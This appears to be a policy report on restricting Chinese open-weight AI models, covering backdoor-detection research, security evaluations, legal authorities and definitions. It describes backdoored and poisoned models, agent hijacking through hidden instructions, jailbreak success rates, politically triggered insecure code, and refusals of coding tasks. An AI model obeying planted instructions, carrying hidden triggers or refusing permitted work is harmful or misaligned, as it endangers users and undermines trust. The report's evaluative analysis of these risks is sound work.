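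Harmless differences in training can cause false alarms. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models when their training used a different learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in the same test. The correction is encouraging, but someone had to think of testing that difference, and an outside auditor usually doesn't know how a developer trained its model.

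Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that insert a chosen name or sentence into their answers whenever they do a certain kind of task, such as writing dialogue. Its method compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. It first finds the tasks on which the two differ most, then looks for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. On 216 poisoned models, it worked better when the poisoning had a stronger effect, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. But the auditor needs a trustworthy original and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. A company could use the method to check a stranger's fine-tuned version of Qwen against Alibaba's own release, but not to check whether Alibaba's release is clean.

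In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested auditing under conditions closer to a regulator's. They built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The auditor has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. Three automated searches never found the trigger. Testing candidate words one by one identified it wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, among about 24,000 random tokens. An auditor can therefore recognise a trigger after guessing it, but real triggers may be phrases that nobody would think to try. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

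Even a good scanner would raise many false alarms because so many models are in circulation. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 1,500 clean models among Qwen's derivatives on Hugging Face alone. A positive result is a good reason to investigate a model, but a negative result from current methods doesn't prove that the model is safe.

### Easy hijacking and insecure code

The best evidence against particular Chinese models concerns ordinary weaknesses that could have arisen without anyone planting them. One is agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as an attacker hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. An agent that follows them might send the attacker its user's files. Another is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse.

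NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's first large comparison, from September 2025, of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow hijackers' instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The 12-fold ratio doesn't measure how often the attacks succeeded, and the announcement included a statement from the Commerce Secretary celebrating American dominance. Even so, the jailbreaking gap is too large to attribute to how the results were presented.

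Self-hosting wouldn't have closed that gap. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than through the developers' APIs. A self-hosting company has to set up any filters, limits on what the agent may do and human approval of risky actions itself.

By the following summer, a different Chinese developer had done much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used the most effective ones against GLM-5.2, with four malicious tasks delivered through emails, calendar events and documents. None succeeded. In a smaller test, with one task and one route, an automated system kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' external filters on and the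 Chinese ones with no added filters. The comparison fairly reflects what a customer gets without extra work, but it doesn't show how much of the difference lies in the weights. Since GLM-5.2 did so much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models, a regulator couldn't assume that the next Chinese model will share DeepSeek's faults.

Political censorship is more closely tied to Chinese origin. NIST found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The effect can depend heavily on language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The published results for that model cover capability and censorship but not security.

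CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, found a possible link between a model's censorship and the security of the code it writes. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, using 121 versions of a description of who the code was for. The researchers ran each combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts per model. With no added description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike used the published weights, so the effect didn't come from filters on DeepSeek's own service, and self-hosting wouldn't remove it. The Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 behaved similarly.

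Each description received only 250 answers, so the Tibet result comes to 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than the 19% rate would produce. A second language model marked the answers, and it agreed with a human on 91% of the 85 answers the human checked. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives a figure for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. There were 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, so the worst would look bad partly by chance. But CrowdStrike says that several descriptions made a statistically significant difference, including mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

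The refusals are harder to explain by chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a complete plan for the task, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike still thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's line taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected its code. Other countries' models could also have unintended associations, and CrowdStrike advises companies to test any coding model in the setting where they will use it.

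CAISI also tests whether models can help hackers, which endangers other people more than the company using the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Anyone who has a model's weights can train such safeguards away, whichever country the model comes from. Forbidding a bank to use Kimi K3 would not stop a criminal from using it.

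### Dependence on the next release

Sharma argues that dependence on a supplier is a greater danger than hidden sabotage. American officials feared that Huawei's equipment would let China spy on networks or switch them off, but she notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor. In her account, Huawei gave China power because its customers could not easily switch suppliers. Chinese state banks lent countries the money to buy the equipment, which then became too deeply embedded to remove cheaply, as the United States found when it tried.

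Her main example is Ethiopia. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered it $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national phone network, without the economic conditions that Western lenders attached. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

Sharma thinks free weights now play the role that cheap credit played then. The weights cost nothing, but running them takes chips, data centres and trained engineers, which Chinese companies are also keen to supply. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business. DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on their hardware the day it came out. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced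 in 2025 consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

She accepts that the comparison with Huawei fails for the weights themselves, which a user can keep forever. Unlike antivirus software, they also don't need constant updates, so a Chinese developer can't disable a model by abandoning it. But the weights become outdated. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. A company that still had only GLM-5.2 a year after its release would probably be well behind competitors.

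That matters less if switching models is easy, and so far it looks fairly easy. Sharma herself calls the dependence shallow and says that moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes days. Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek and Qwen's rapid rise among new derivatives both suggest that companies and developers will readily switch model families. A company that changes base models has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, which takes time and money, but far less than replacing the equipment on thousands of phone masts. Switching becomes harder as a company builds more tools around one family and hires people who know only that family.

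The comparison with Huawei works best for a government that takes Chinese models, chips, cloud services and loans together. An American bank that runs Qwen on its own Nvidia chips has taken only the weights, and can look for its next model elsewhere. Competition between Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai gives the bank some protection against any one of them, but would not help if Beijing restricted exports of advanced weights from all of them, as it is reportedly considering.

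Companies can also become dependent on suppliers outside China, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. Unlike those customers, a company that self-hosts Kimi K3 would at least keep the version it had. It can prepare for losing later versions by keeping its training data and tests ready for use with another model, or by building on more than one base model, as some projects in Southeast Asia do.

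A ban on Chinese models would make companies that already use them pay to switch immediately. The dependence argument therefore supports banning existing use only if the cost of switching is likely to grow a lot, and there is little evidence yet that it will for companies that have taken only the weights.

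## Whether existing legal powers reach model weights

If the Commerce Department wanted to ban a Chinese model's weights without waiting for Congress, it would probably use the ICTS rules, which cover dealings between private parties. It would have to establish five things:

1. Weights are information and communications technology, of a kind that the rules list.
2. Downloading, hosting or using them is a transaction.
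3. A foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest in the property involved.
4. A foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the company that developed or supplied them.
5. The transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

Commerce does not appear to have made this argument about a weights file in any published decision, so the best available test is to compare each premise with the text.

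### Weights as technology, downloads as transactions

The definition of ICTS includes "software", which fits weights poorly because a programmer would call them data that software reads. But the definition also covers any "other product or service" meant mainly to "enable" information processing, and a language model cannot process anything without its weights. A developer could reply that a free file of numbers is information, not a product for processing it. That argument is weaker for weights than for a table of census figures, because nobody reads weights and they are useful only when a computer calculates with them.

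AI is among the listed technologies. A bank's use of Qwen might also come under critical infrastructure, which includes financial services in CustomsMobile's copy of the rules. The rules have a separate category for connected software applications, which handle data over the internet. That category covers DeepSeek's app but not its weights. Listing a technology only makes it open to review. Commerce explained in the Federal Register that it is concerned about risky transactions involving these technologies, not the technologies in general.

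The second premise is easier to establish. Downloading a file is an acquisition, and if the file comes from abroad it is also an importation, because Commerce counts electronic transmission as importation. A host that accepts a free licence is "dealing in" the technology, and running the model is "use".

The rules also cover files that a company already has. They apply to transactions since 19 January 2021, before DeepSeek released its first models in 2023. Companies asked Commerce to set a time limit after which it could no longer review a completed transaction. Commerce refused, saying that a completed transaction can become riskier as circumstances change. It also treats each new delivery under an old contract as a new transaction, and by the same logic each new run of an old file would be a new use.

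### Whether a foreign developer has an interest in a free file

IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute behind the ICTS rules, covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A paid contract for DeepSeek's API easily qualifies. Whether published weights qualify may depend on the licence. Moonshot keeps contractual rights over large companies that host Kimi K3, which is plainly an interest. Z.ai, by contrast, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice on copies, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects weights.

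Commerce reads "interest" to mean any interest, direct or indirect. But in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court limited what counts as property. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace, including programs that the service's creators could no longer change or remove. The court held that nobody could own these programs, so they were not property and IEEPA did not allow the Treasury to block them.

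A company running GLM-5.2 could make a similar argument, since Z.ai can't alter, recall or charge for the company's copy. The government would answer that Z.ai still holds whatever rights it licensed, whereas nobody held any rights in the Tornado Cash programs. So a Chinese developer's weights are easier to ban if it keeps more control through its licence.

### Jurisdiction over the developer

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all have their headquarters in China, so this premise is easy to establish. The rules cover technology that such a company "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied", so the premise still holds when an American host supplies a model that one of these companies developed.

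The definition also covers individual citizens and residents of China, wherever they are, unless they are also American citizens or permanent residents. Read literally, the rules cover a version of Llama that a Chinese doctoral student in Toronto fine-tunes and uploads. Commerce says it would drop a review that found no undue risk, so the student's protection depends on the department's judgement of risk.

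### Whether the risk is undue

Commerce could make much the same case against DeepSeek's app and API as it made against Kaspersky's antivirus software. But that case doesn't apply to self-hosted weights, which send the developer no data and don't rely on its updates. Commerce would need to base a case against those weights on a different risk, such as a hidden trigger, insecure code or dependence on later releases.

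Officials have not always distinguished between the two cases. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products. According to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026), the department cited "multiple threat vectors" and the possible transfer of sensitive data to China. The concern about data transfer does not apply to a file on an isolated machine.

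The Commerce Department could argue that a Chinese model falls under the broad category of "unacceptable risk" to national security because Beijing can order its developer to plant a backdoor and no scan reliably finds backdoors. But the same argument applies to any Chinese product too complicated to inspect. The department would also have to explain why safeguards, such as keeping the model off sensitive networks, would not be enough.

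The procedure makes it hard for users to raise that point. When Commerce can't identify the users, it may notify only the supplier, partly because it expects that unidentified users will often have no special information to offer. But users who host the weights themselves do have such information. A hospital running Z.ai's model, for example, knows which records the model can read and which programs it can run, and Z.ai doesn't.

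A court might not scrutinise Commerce closely on any of this. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) thinks the department has defined its authority so broadly that challenges "will be highly constrained". The case against hosted Chinese services is strong, but the case against self-hosted weights depends on the broadest phrase in the risk test and on judges deferring to the government about that phrase.

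### Whether weights count as open-source software

The connected vehicles rule's exclusion for open-source software requires complete, human-readable source code, and weights are not human-readable. A developer could argue that a model's source code is its architecture code and that the weights are only data, in which case publishing both would be enough. On a stricter reading, the complete source includes the training code and data that produced the weights, and few open-weight models would meet that requirement.

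The stricter reading better fits the reasoning behind the rule, since outsiders can't find sabotage by reading weights, as they might by reading source code. Even on the looser reading, Kimi K3's terms for large hosts might not meet the requirement that users be free to redistribute the software. A company that fine-tuned a model and didn't release the result could also lose the exclusion.

None of this would protect weights from the general ICTS rules, which have no such exclusion. Commerce declined companies' request to exempt information in the public domain, but it remains open to exemptions if experience shows that some kinds of transaction are safe. It has treated published weights more leniently in export law. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of powerful closed models but exempted open-weight ones. That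 rule concerned models leaving the United States, and Commerce rescinded it in November 2026.

### The exception for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president regulate imports of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. The statute lists examples such as publications, films and photographs. In 1994 Congress added CD-ROMs and the phrase "regardless of format or medium of transmission", as the federal district court in Washington recounted in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*. Since the ICTS rules rest on IEEPA, the exception limits them too.

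That 2020 case arose after President Trump ordered Commerce to ban dealings with two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. The government argued that it was regulating business services to TikTok, not the videos on it. The judge found that a ban meant to end Americans' use of the app would indirectly regulate the videos and photographs they exchanged with people abroad, so it probably exceeded the authority IEEPA grants. President Biden withdrew both orders in 2021, before an appeals court ruled on the question.

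TikTok won because of what its users shared, not because the app itself was information. Self-hosted weights carry no messages between people, so a challenger would have to show that the weights themselves are informational material. It would help that the exception's list of examples is open-ended and that the weights are a finished work their developer has published. Treasury regulations have long limited the exception to works that already exist when the deal is made. Published weights meet that requirement, but a hosted model's answers probably don't, because the model generates them only when a user asks.

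The government would reply that weights are closer to a machine part than to a book, because people obtain them to make a computer do something. It could also leave downloads alone and ban particular uses, such as running a Chinese model in a power station's control room, which would regulate the operation of equipment more than the import of information. No court appears to have decided whether the exception covers weights, and a complete ban on downloading them would be the most open to challenge under it.

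### Free speech

A new statute would not remove the First Amendment obstacle, because the amendment limits Congress as well as the president. Foreign companies abroad generally can't invoke the amendment, but Americans can claim a right to receive what those companies publish. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda.

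It is less clear whether weights are speech at all. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code. *Banning What Beats Us* (polispandit, 2026) calls this the closest precedent for controlling published weights, because a court held that source code is protected speech and the government backed down. The precedent is weaker than that suggests. A panel of appeals judges also ruled for Bernstein, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

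*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But programmers can't read weights the way they read source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. The government would make the same argument about weights.

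The two rulings on Chinese apps had different outcomes. In 2020 a judge in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban on free-speech grounds. Many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app, and the government had narrower options, such as keeping it off official devices. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied. It then asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and whether it burdened much more speech than necessary. It found that preventing China from collecting data on 170 million American users was enough to justify the law.

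The *Garland* ruling would help the government defend a ban on DeepSeek's app, which, like TikTok, collects Americans' data. It would help much less with a ban on self-hosted weights, which send no data to China, and the Court stressed that its decision was narrow. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, but a ban for that reason would target the content of speech, and courts rarely uphold such laws.

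### The Supreme Court's ruling on emergency powers

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) matters to anyone who relies on IEEPA. President Trump had used the statute to tax imports, but on 20 February the Court held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the words the president relied on "cannot bear such weight", and that no earlier president had read the statute that way.

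A ban on weights has a stronger legal basis than a tariff. IEEPA never mentions tariffs, but it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" the acquisition, use and importation of foreign property. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes the dissent as observing that neither the challengers nor the majority disputed a president's power to impose total embargoes. Commerce has also used this authority against Kaspersky and Chinese car software.

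Roberts also wrote that such a large power needs clear authorisation from Congress, and a company could argue that banning a general-purpose technology used by much of American industry needs it too. But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, and the statute is already fairly clear, because it lists "use" among the things a president may prohibit.

### What the Entity List and sanctions would stop

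In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" against Chinese AI companies, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. The two measures are very different. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes the Entity List as a limit on what listed parties can buy from the United States. This is more accurate than Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which gets the direction of the restriction wrong when it reports that listing Chinese developers would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". If Commerce listed DeepSeek, an American company would need a licence to send it controlled chips or software, but not to download its weights.

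Listing could still deter customers, and it would be a serious step in relations with China. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Bessent's statement, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some listings seemed certain. By mid-October, no Chinese open-weight developer had been listed over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

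Export controls delay future models more than they restrict existing ones. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a Commerce rule that restricts data centres anywhere in the world from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power to companies based in China. Losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the gap between Moonshot's major releases from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule may go beyond the statute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised that its export rules did not cover computing services, and had supported a bill to extend them.

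Treasury sanctions can apply to American customers. When the Treasury blocks a company, it freezes the company's property in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with the company. If it blocked DeepSeek and Moonshot, paying for DeepSeek's API or signing a hosting agreement with Moonshot would be illegal. Sanctions on Alibaba would also cut Americans off from its cloud services and online marketplaces. But most Treasury sanctions are also imposed under IEEPA, so running model weights downloaded before the sanctions would raise the same questions about property and informational materials.

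The State Department has its own sanctions powers. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets, The Korea Times reports. They were Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, whose founder was a former Google engineer, an investor, and three related entities. None was a major open-weight developer.

### Four measures that officials dropped in 2025

Axios reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had considered four measures against Chinese models the year before, and that officials who wanted to limit regulation blocked all of them. The report relied on two unnamed sources close to the administration, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to requests for comment.

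One source described three of the measures. Commerce considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese developers. The White House also considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.

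The warning would have needed no new legal power, since it would have bound nobody. Researchers have no reliable way to find hidden triggers in a model, so no host could honestly guarantee that a model has none, and a cautious company would have treated the hosting order as a ban. An executive order alone can't give customers a right to sue. The White House could more plausibly have used IEEPA to prohibit hosting, then permitted it only for companies that accepted liability.

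The other source said that in the summer of 2025 Commerce circulated draft rules within the administration to use its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. If so, at least some officials thought those powers could reach published weights. But nobody has published the draft, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered downloads or only commercial hosting, or how it dealt with IEEPA's exceptions.

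All four options remain available. In August 2026 the White House adopted a voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, and the question of Chinese models is still being negotiated separately.

### Enforcing a ban on hosts, clouds and users

Restricting only the supplier was enough in Kaspersky's case, but doing the same with an AI model would leave every existing copy of its weights in use. The Commerce Department would also have to act against American hosts or users.

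Public hosts are the easiest to reach. Commerce could order Hugging Face to remove DeepSeek's official files and OpenRouter to stop passing requests to DeepSeek's models, and anyone could check whether they had complied. Companies that sell access to a model have to advertise it, and they have bank accounts and lawyers. App stores and payment companies could make the hosted services less convenient to use, although Tom's Hardware notes that users could get round a website block with a VPN. Removing the weights from Hugging Face wouldn't remove them from other download sites or from torrents, where users pass files directly to one another.

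Cloud companies that rent out machines are harder to use as enforcers. Under the new rule on overseas computing, data centres should find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. A cloud company can do that from contracts and company records, and it can measure how much computing power it supplies. But to enforce a model ban, it would have to know which files an American customer runs, which would mean inspecting the customer's private work.

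Commerce would mostly depend on what people tell it about the models a company runs on its own machines. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from a break-in by OpenAI's models, because the safety filters on leading closed models had hindered the work. Uren could report this because Hugging Face had described it publicly. An outsider would otherwise have had little chance of knowing.

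Banks and listed companies would probably obey a ban that hobbyists and criminals could ignore. A large company has more trouble keeping a violation secret than an individual does, because its employees can report it. Commerce can also require any person to provide information under oath, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rules. A bank is unlikely to risk prosecution to save money on tokens.

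Even an inspector with full access to a company's servers might not know what to look for. A digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy of a published file, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. Commerce would have to answer those questions in the rule before anyone could enforce it.

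## Defining a covered model

Officials have to define which original models a ban covers before they can decide how it applies to a start-up's improved version of a Chinese model. Laws and proposals contain six tests for this, based on: the developer's name, its country and owners, the control it keeps over the model, the computing power used in training, the model's measured abilities, or whether the developer appears on an official list. The results of these tests differ most for open-weight models, because the company that made the weights and the company that runs them can be in different countries.

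### A named developer

S. 765, a Senate bill, would make federal agencies remove DeepSeek from their systems. According to Congress Docket's unofficial summary, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the "covered application" is the DeepSeek application or any successor "developed or provided by High Flyer or an entity owned by High Flyer". High Flyer is the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write removal standards, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers. Agencies using an exception would have to document how they were reducing the risk. A House bill, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, also targets DeepSeek.

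The bill's test is easy to apply because it names DeepSeek, but it doesn't cover models from Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai, and Congress would have to legislate again to add each of them. The bill covers successors, so DeepSeek couldn't avoid it by renaming its app. But its engineers could leave and start a company in which High Flyer has no stake, and the bill wouldn't cover that company's products.

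It is also unclear whether the word "application" covers model weights. It clearly covers DeepSeek's phone app. But if an agency runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server behind its own chat page, the agency has built the application itself and High Flyer provides no service. A lawyer could argue either way, and Congress could settle the question by adding the word "model".

### The developer's country and owners

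The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in June 2025, would keep federal agencies from buying or using AI from developers tied to foreign adversaries. This test would cover DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai without naming them, as well as any Chinese start-up that releases its first model next year.

Commerce's November 2026 rule on overseas computing contains a working version of the test, although it applies to data-centre customers rather than developers of models that Americans use. It covers companies "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in", Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to the National Law Review. There are 22 embargoed countries, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), many more than the ICTS rules list as foreign adversaries. The embargo list would cover a Belarusian developer but the ICTS list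 would not, so anyone drafting a model ban has to choose which list to use.

A Chinese company can't avoid the headquarters test by opening a foreign subsidiary. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 that applies existing chip restrictions to such subsidiaries wherever they operate. Moving the parent company abroad could avoid the test, if it has no Chinese parent of its own.

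Companies can also avoid rules based on ownership thresholds by changing who owns their shares. In September 2025 Commerce extended the Entity List's licensing requirements to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. A listed owner could keep a company outside the rule by cutting its stake to 49%, provided no other listed party held shares. Commerce suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 under a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025). The ICTS rules are harder to avoid because they also count control through contracts and informal arrangements, but these are much harder for an outsider to see.

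A company's headquarters is usually easy to look up, but tracing its owners takes more work. Under the computing rule, that work falls to companies with some bargaining power. Chip exporters are expected to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on who owns its customers, and they have to resolve any gap before proceeding. A hospital that downloads free weights has no such power over the developer, which may not even know the hospital exists. Even routine supply-chain checks could also expose foreign companies to retaliation under Chinese regulations issued in April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Intel Report*.

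The test uses nationality as a sign of danger, but it doesn't show whether a government has demanded users' data or ordered a developer to plant a trigger.

The definition also has to specify when a government's power over the developer counts. Concerns about data depend on which government has that power now, while concerns about a trigger depend on which government had it during training, because the trigger stays in the weights when the company moves.

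### Continuing control, remote access and data exposure

In July 2026 an industry statement proposed a test based on continuing foreign control, remote access or data exposure. The test would cover a model only while at least one of these conditions holds, so the developer's nationality alone would not be enough.

Whether a model is covered can then depend on who runs it and whether its developer has access. Kimi K3 would be covered on Moonshot's own servers. It would be permitted if an American cloud company ran a fixed copy of the weights, unless that company gave Moonshot access.

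The connected vehicles rule already uses a similar idea. Its exemption for older software depends on who can still alter the code, even when a Chinese company wrote it.

Control is harder to define for weights. Moonshot's licence terms for large hosts give it commercial power over who sells Kimi K3 but no technical power over what an existing copy does. Automatic updates are a more serious problem. If a host installs every new version a developer publishes, the developer can change what the host's customers use without connecting to the host's servers. A sensible rule would require the host to keep a fixed version and test each replacement.

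An organisation that self-hosts can check most of this by recording the version it runs and watching for unexpected network traffic, but a buyer of a finished product has to rely on the vendor. A developer could exploit that reliance by working through an American company that looks independent but passes data back to the developer. The computing rule closes a similar gap by covering access that a restricted company obtains through an intermediary, and a model rule could do the same.

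The test addresses the data risk very well. It does not address a trigger already in the weights when they are downloaded, which works without any connection to its author, or a model's tendency to write insecure code. A government that adopted this test alone would have to accept those risks or test models for them separately.

### Training compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. A common estimate is

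$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it.

DeepSeek reports that V3, the model from which it made R1, uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ training operations. The best-known American threshold, $10^{26}$, is about 30 times higher.

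That threshold comes from export category 4E091, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The category covered the parameters (weights) of models trained using $10^{26}$ or more operations, according to JD Supra. It was meant to keep hostile actors from obtaining advanced American weights. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that diversion was an even greater danger for weights than for chips, because a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. Exporting covered weights to any country would have required a licence. The rule placed no new restriction on using the same models through an app or API.

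According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the category also covered weights that a foreign company trained on chips subject to American export rules. When it issued the rule, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria.

The category had three exemptions, all of them based on published weights:

1. The category excluded weights that a developer had already published.
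2. It excluded a closed model built on published weights, provided the additional training took no more than $10^{25}$ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
3. It excluded any closed model that had taken less compute than the largest model with published weights.

Under the third exemption, if Moonshot had published a model that took $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, every closed American model trained with fewer operations would have left the category. This makes some sense, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one, but it gave foreign developers a way to raise an American threshold.

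"Published" also has a narrower meaning in export law than in ordinary speech. Material counts as published only if people can pass it on without restriction, so the exemption depended on a model's licence, according to Mondaq. GLM-5.2's MIT licence would easily qualify, but Kimi K3's terms for large hosts might not.

Training compute is hard for anyone but the developer to check. The weights file and its code reveal $N$, but not how many tokens the model trained on or how many times it went through them. A regulator would have to rely on the developer's records, or estimate compute from the developer's chips and electricity use. A developer could stay below the limit by using better data, by distilling another model, or by letting its model calculate for longer when it answers. All three methods make the threshold a worse proxy for capability, which is how Jenner & Block describes it.

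Companies never had to comply with 4E091. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace the Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. But its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and the law firm Pillsbury says that companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it for themselves.

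BIS formally ended category 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted overseas computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including that category. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms this and adds that BIS removed the provision on foreign-made weights. BIS kept some chip provisions, including an exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips.

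No general export category for advanced weights has replaced 4E091. Commerce can still restrict a particular developer's models by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, five months before 4E091 disappeared.

### Measured capability

A government can test what a model does instead of using compute as a proxy. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" but does not ban them. It defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Benchmarks are one way to show that a model has them, although the law also presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations does.

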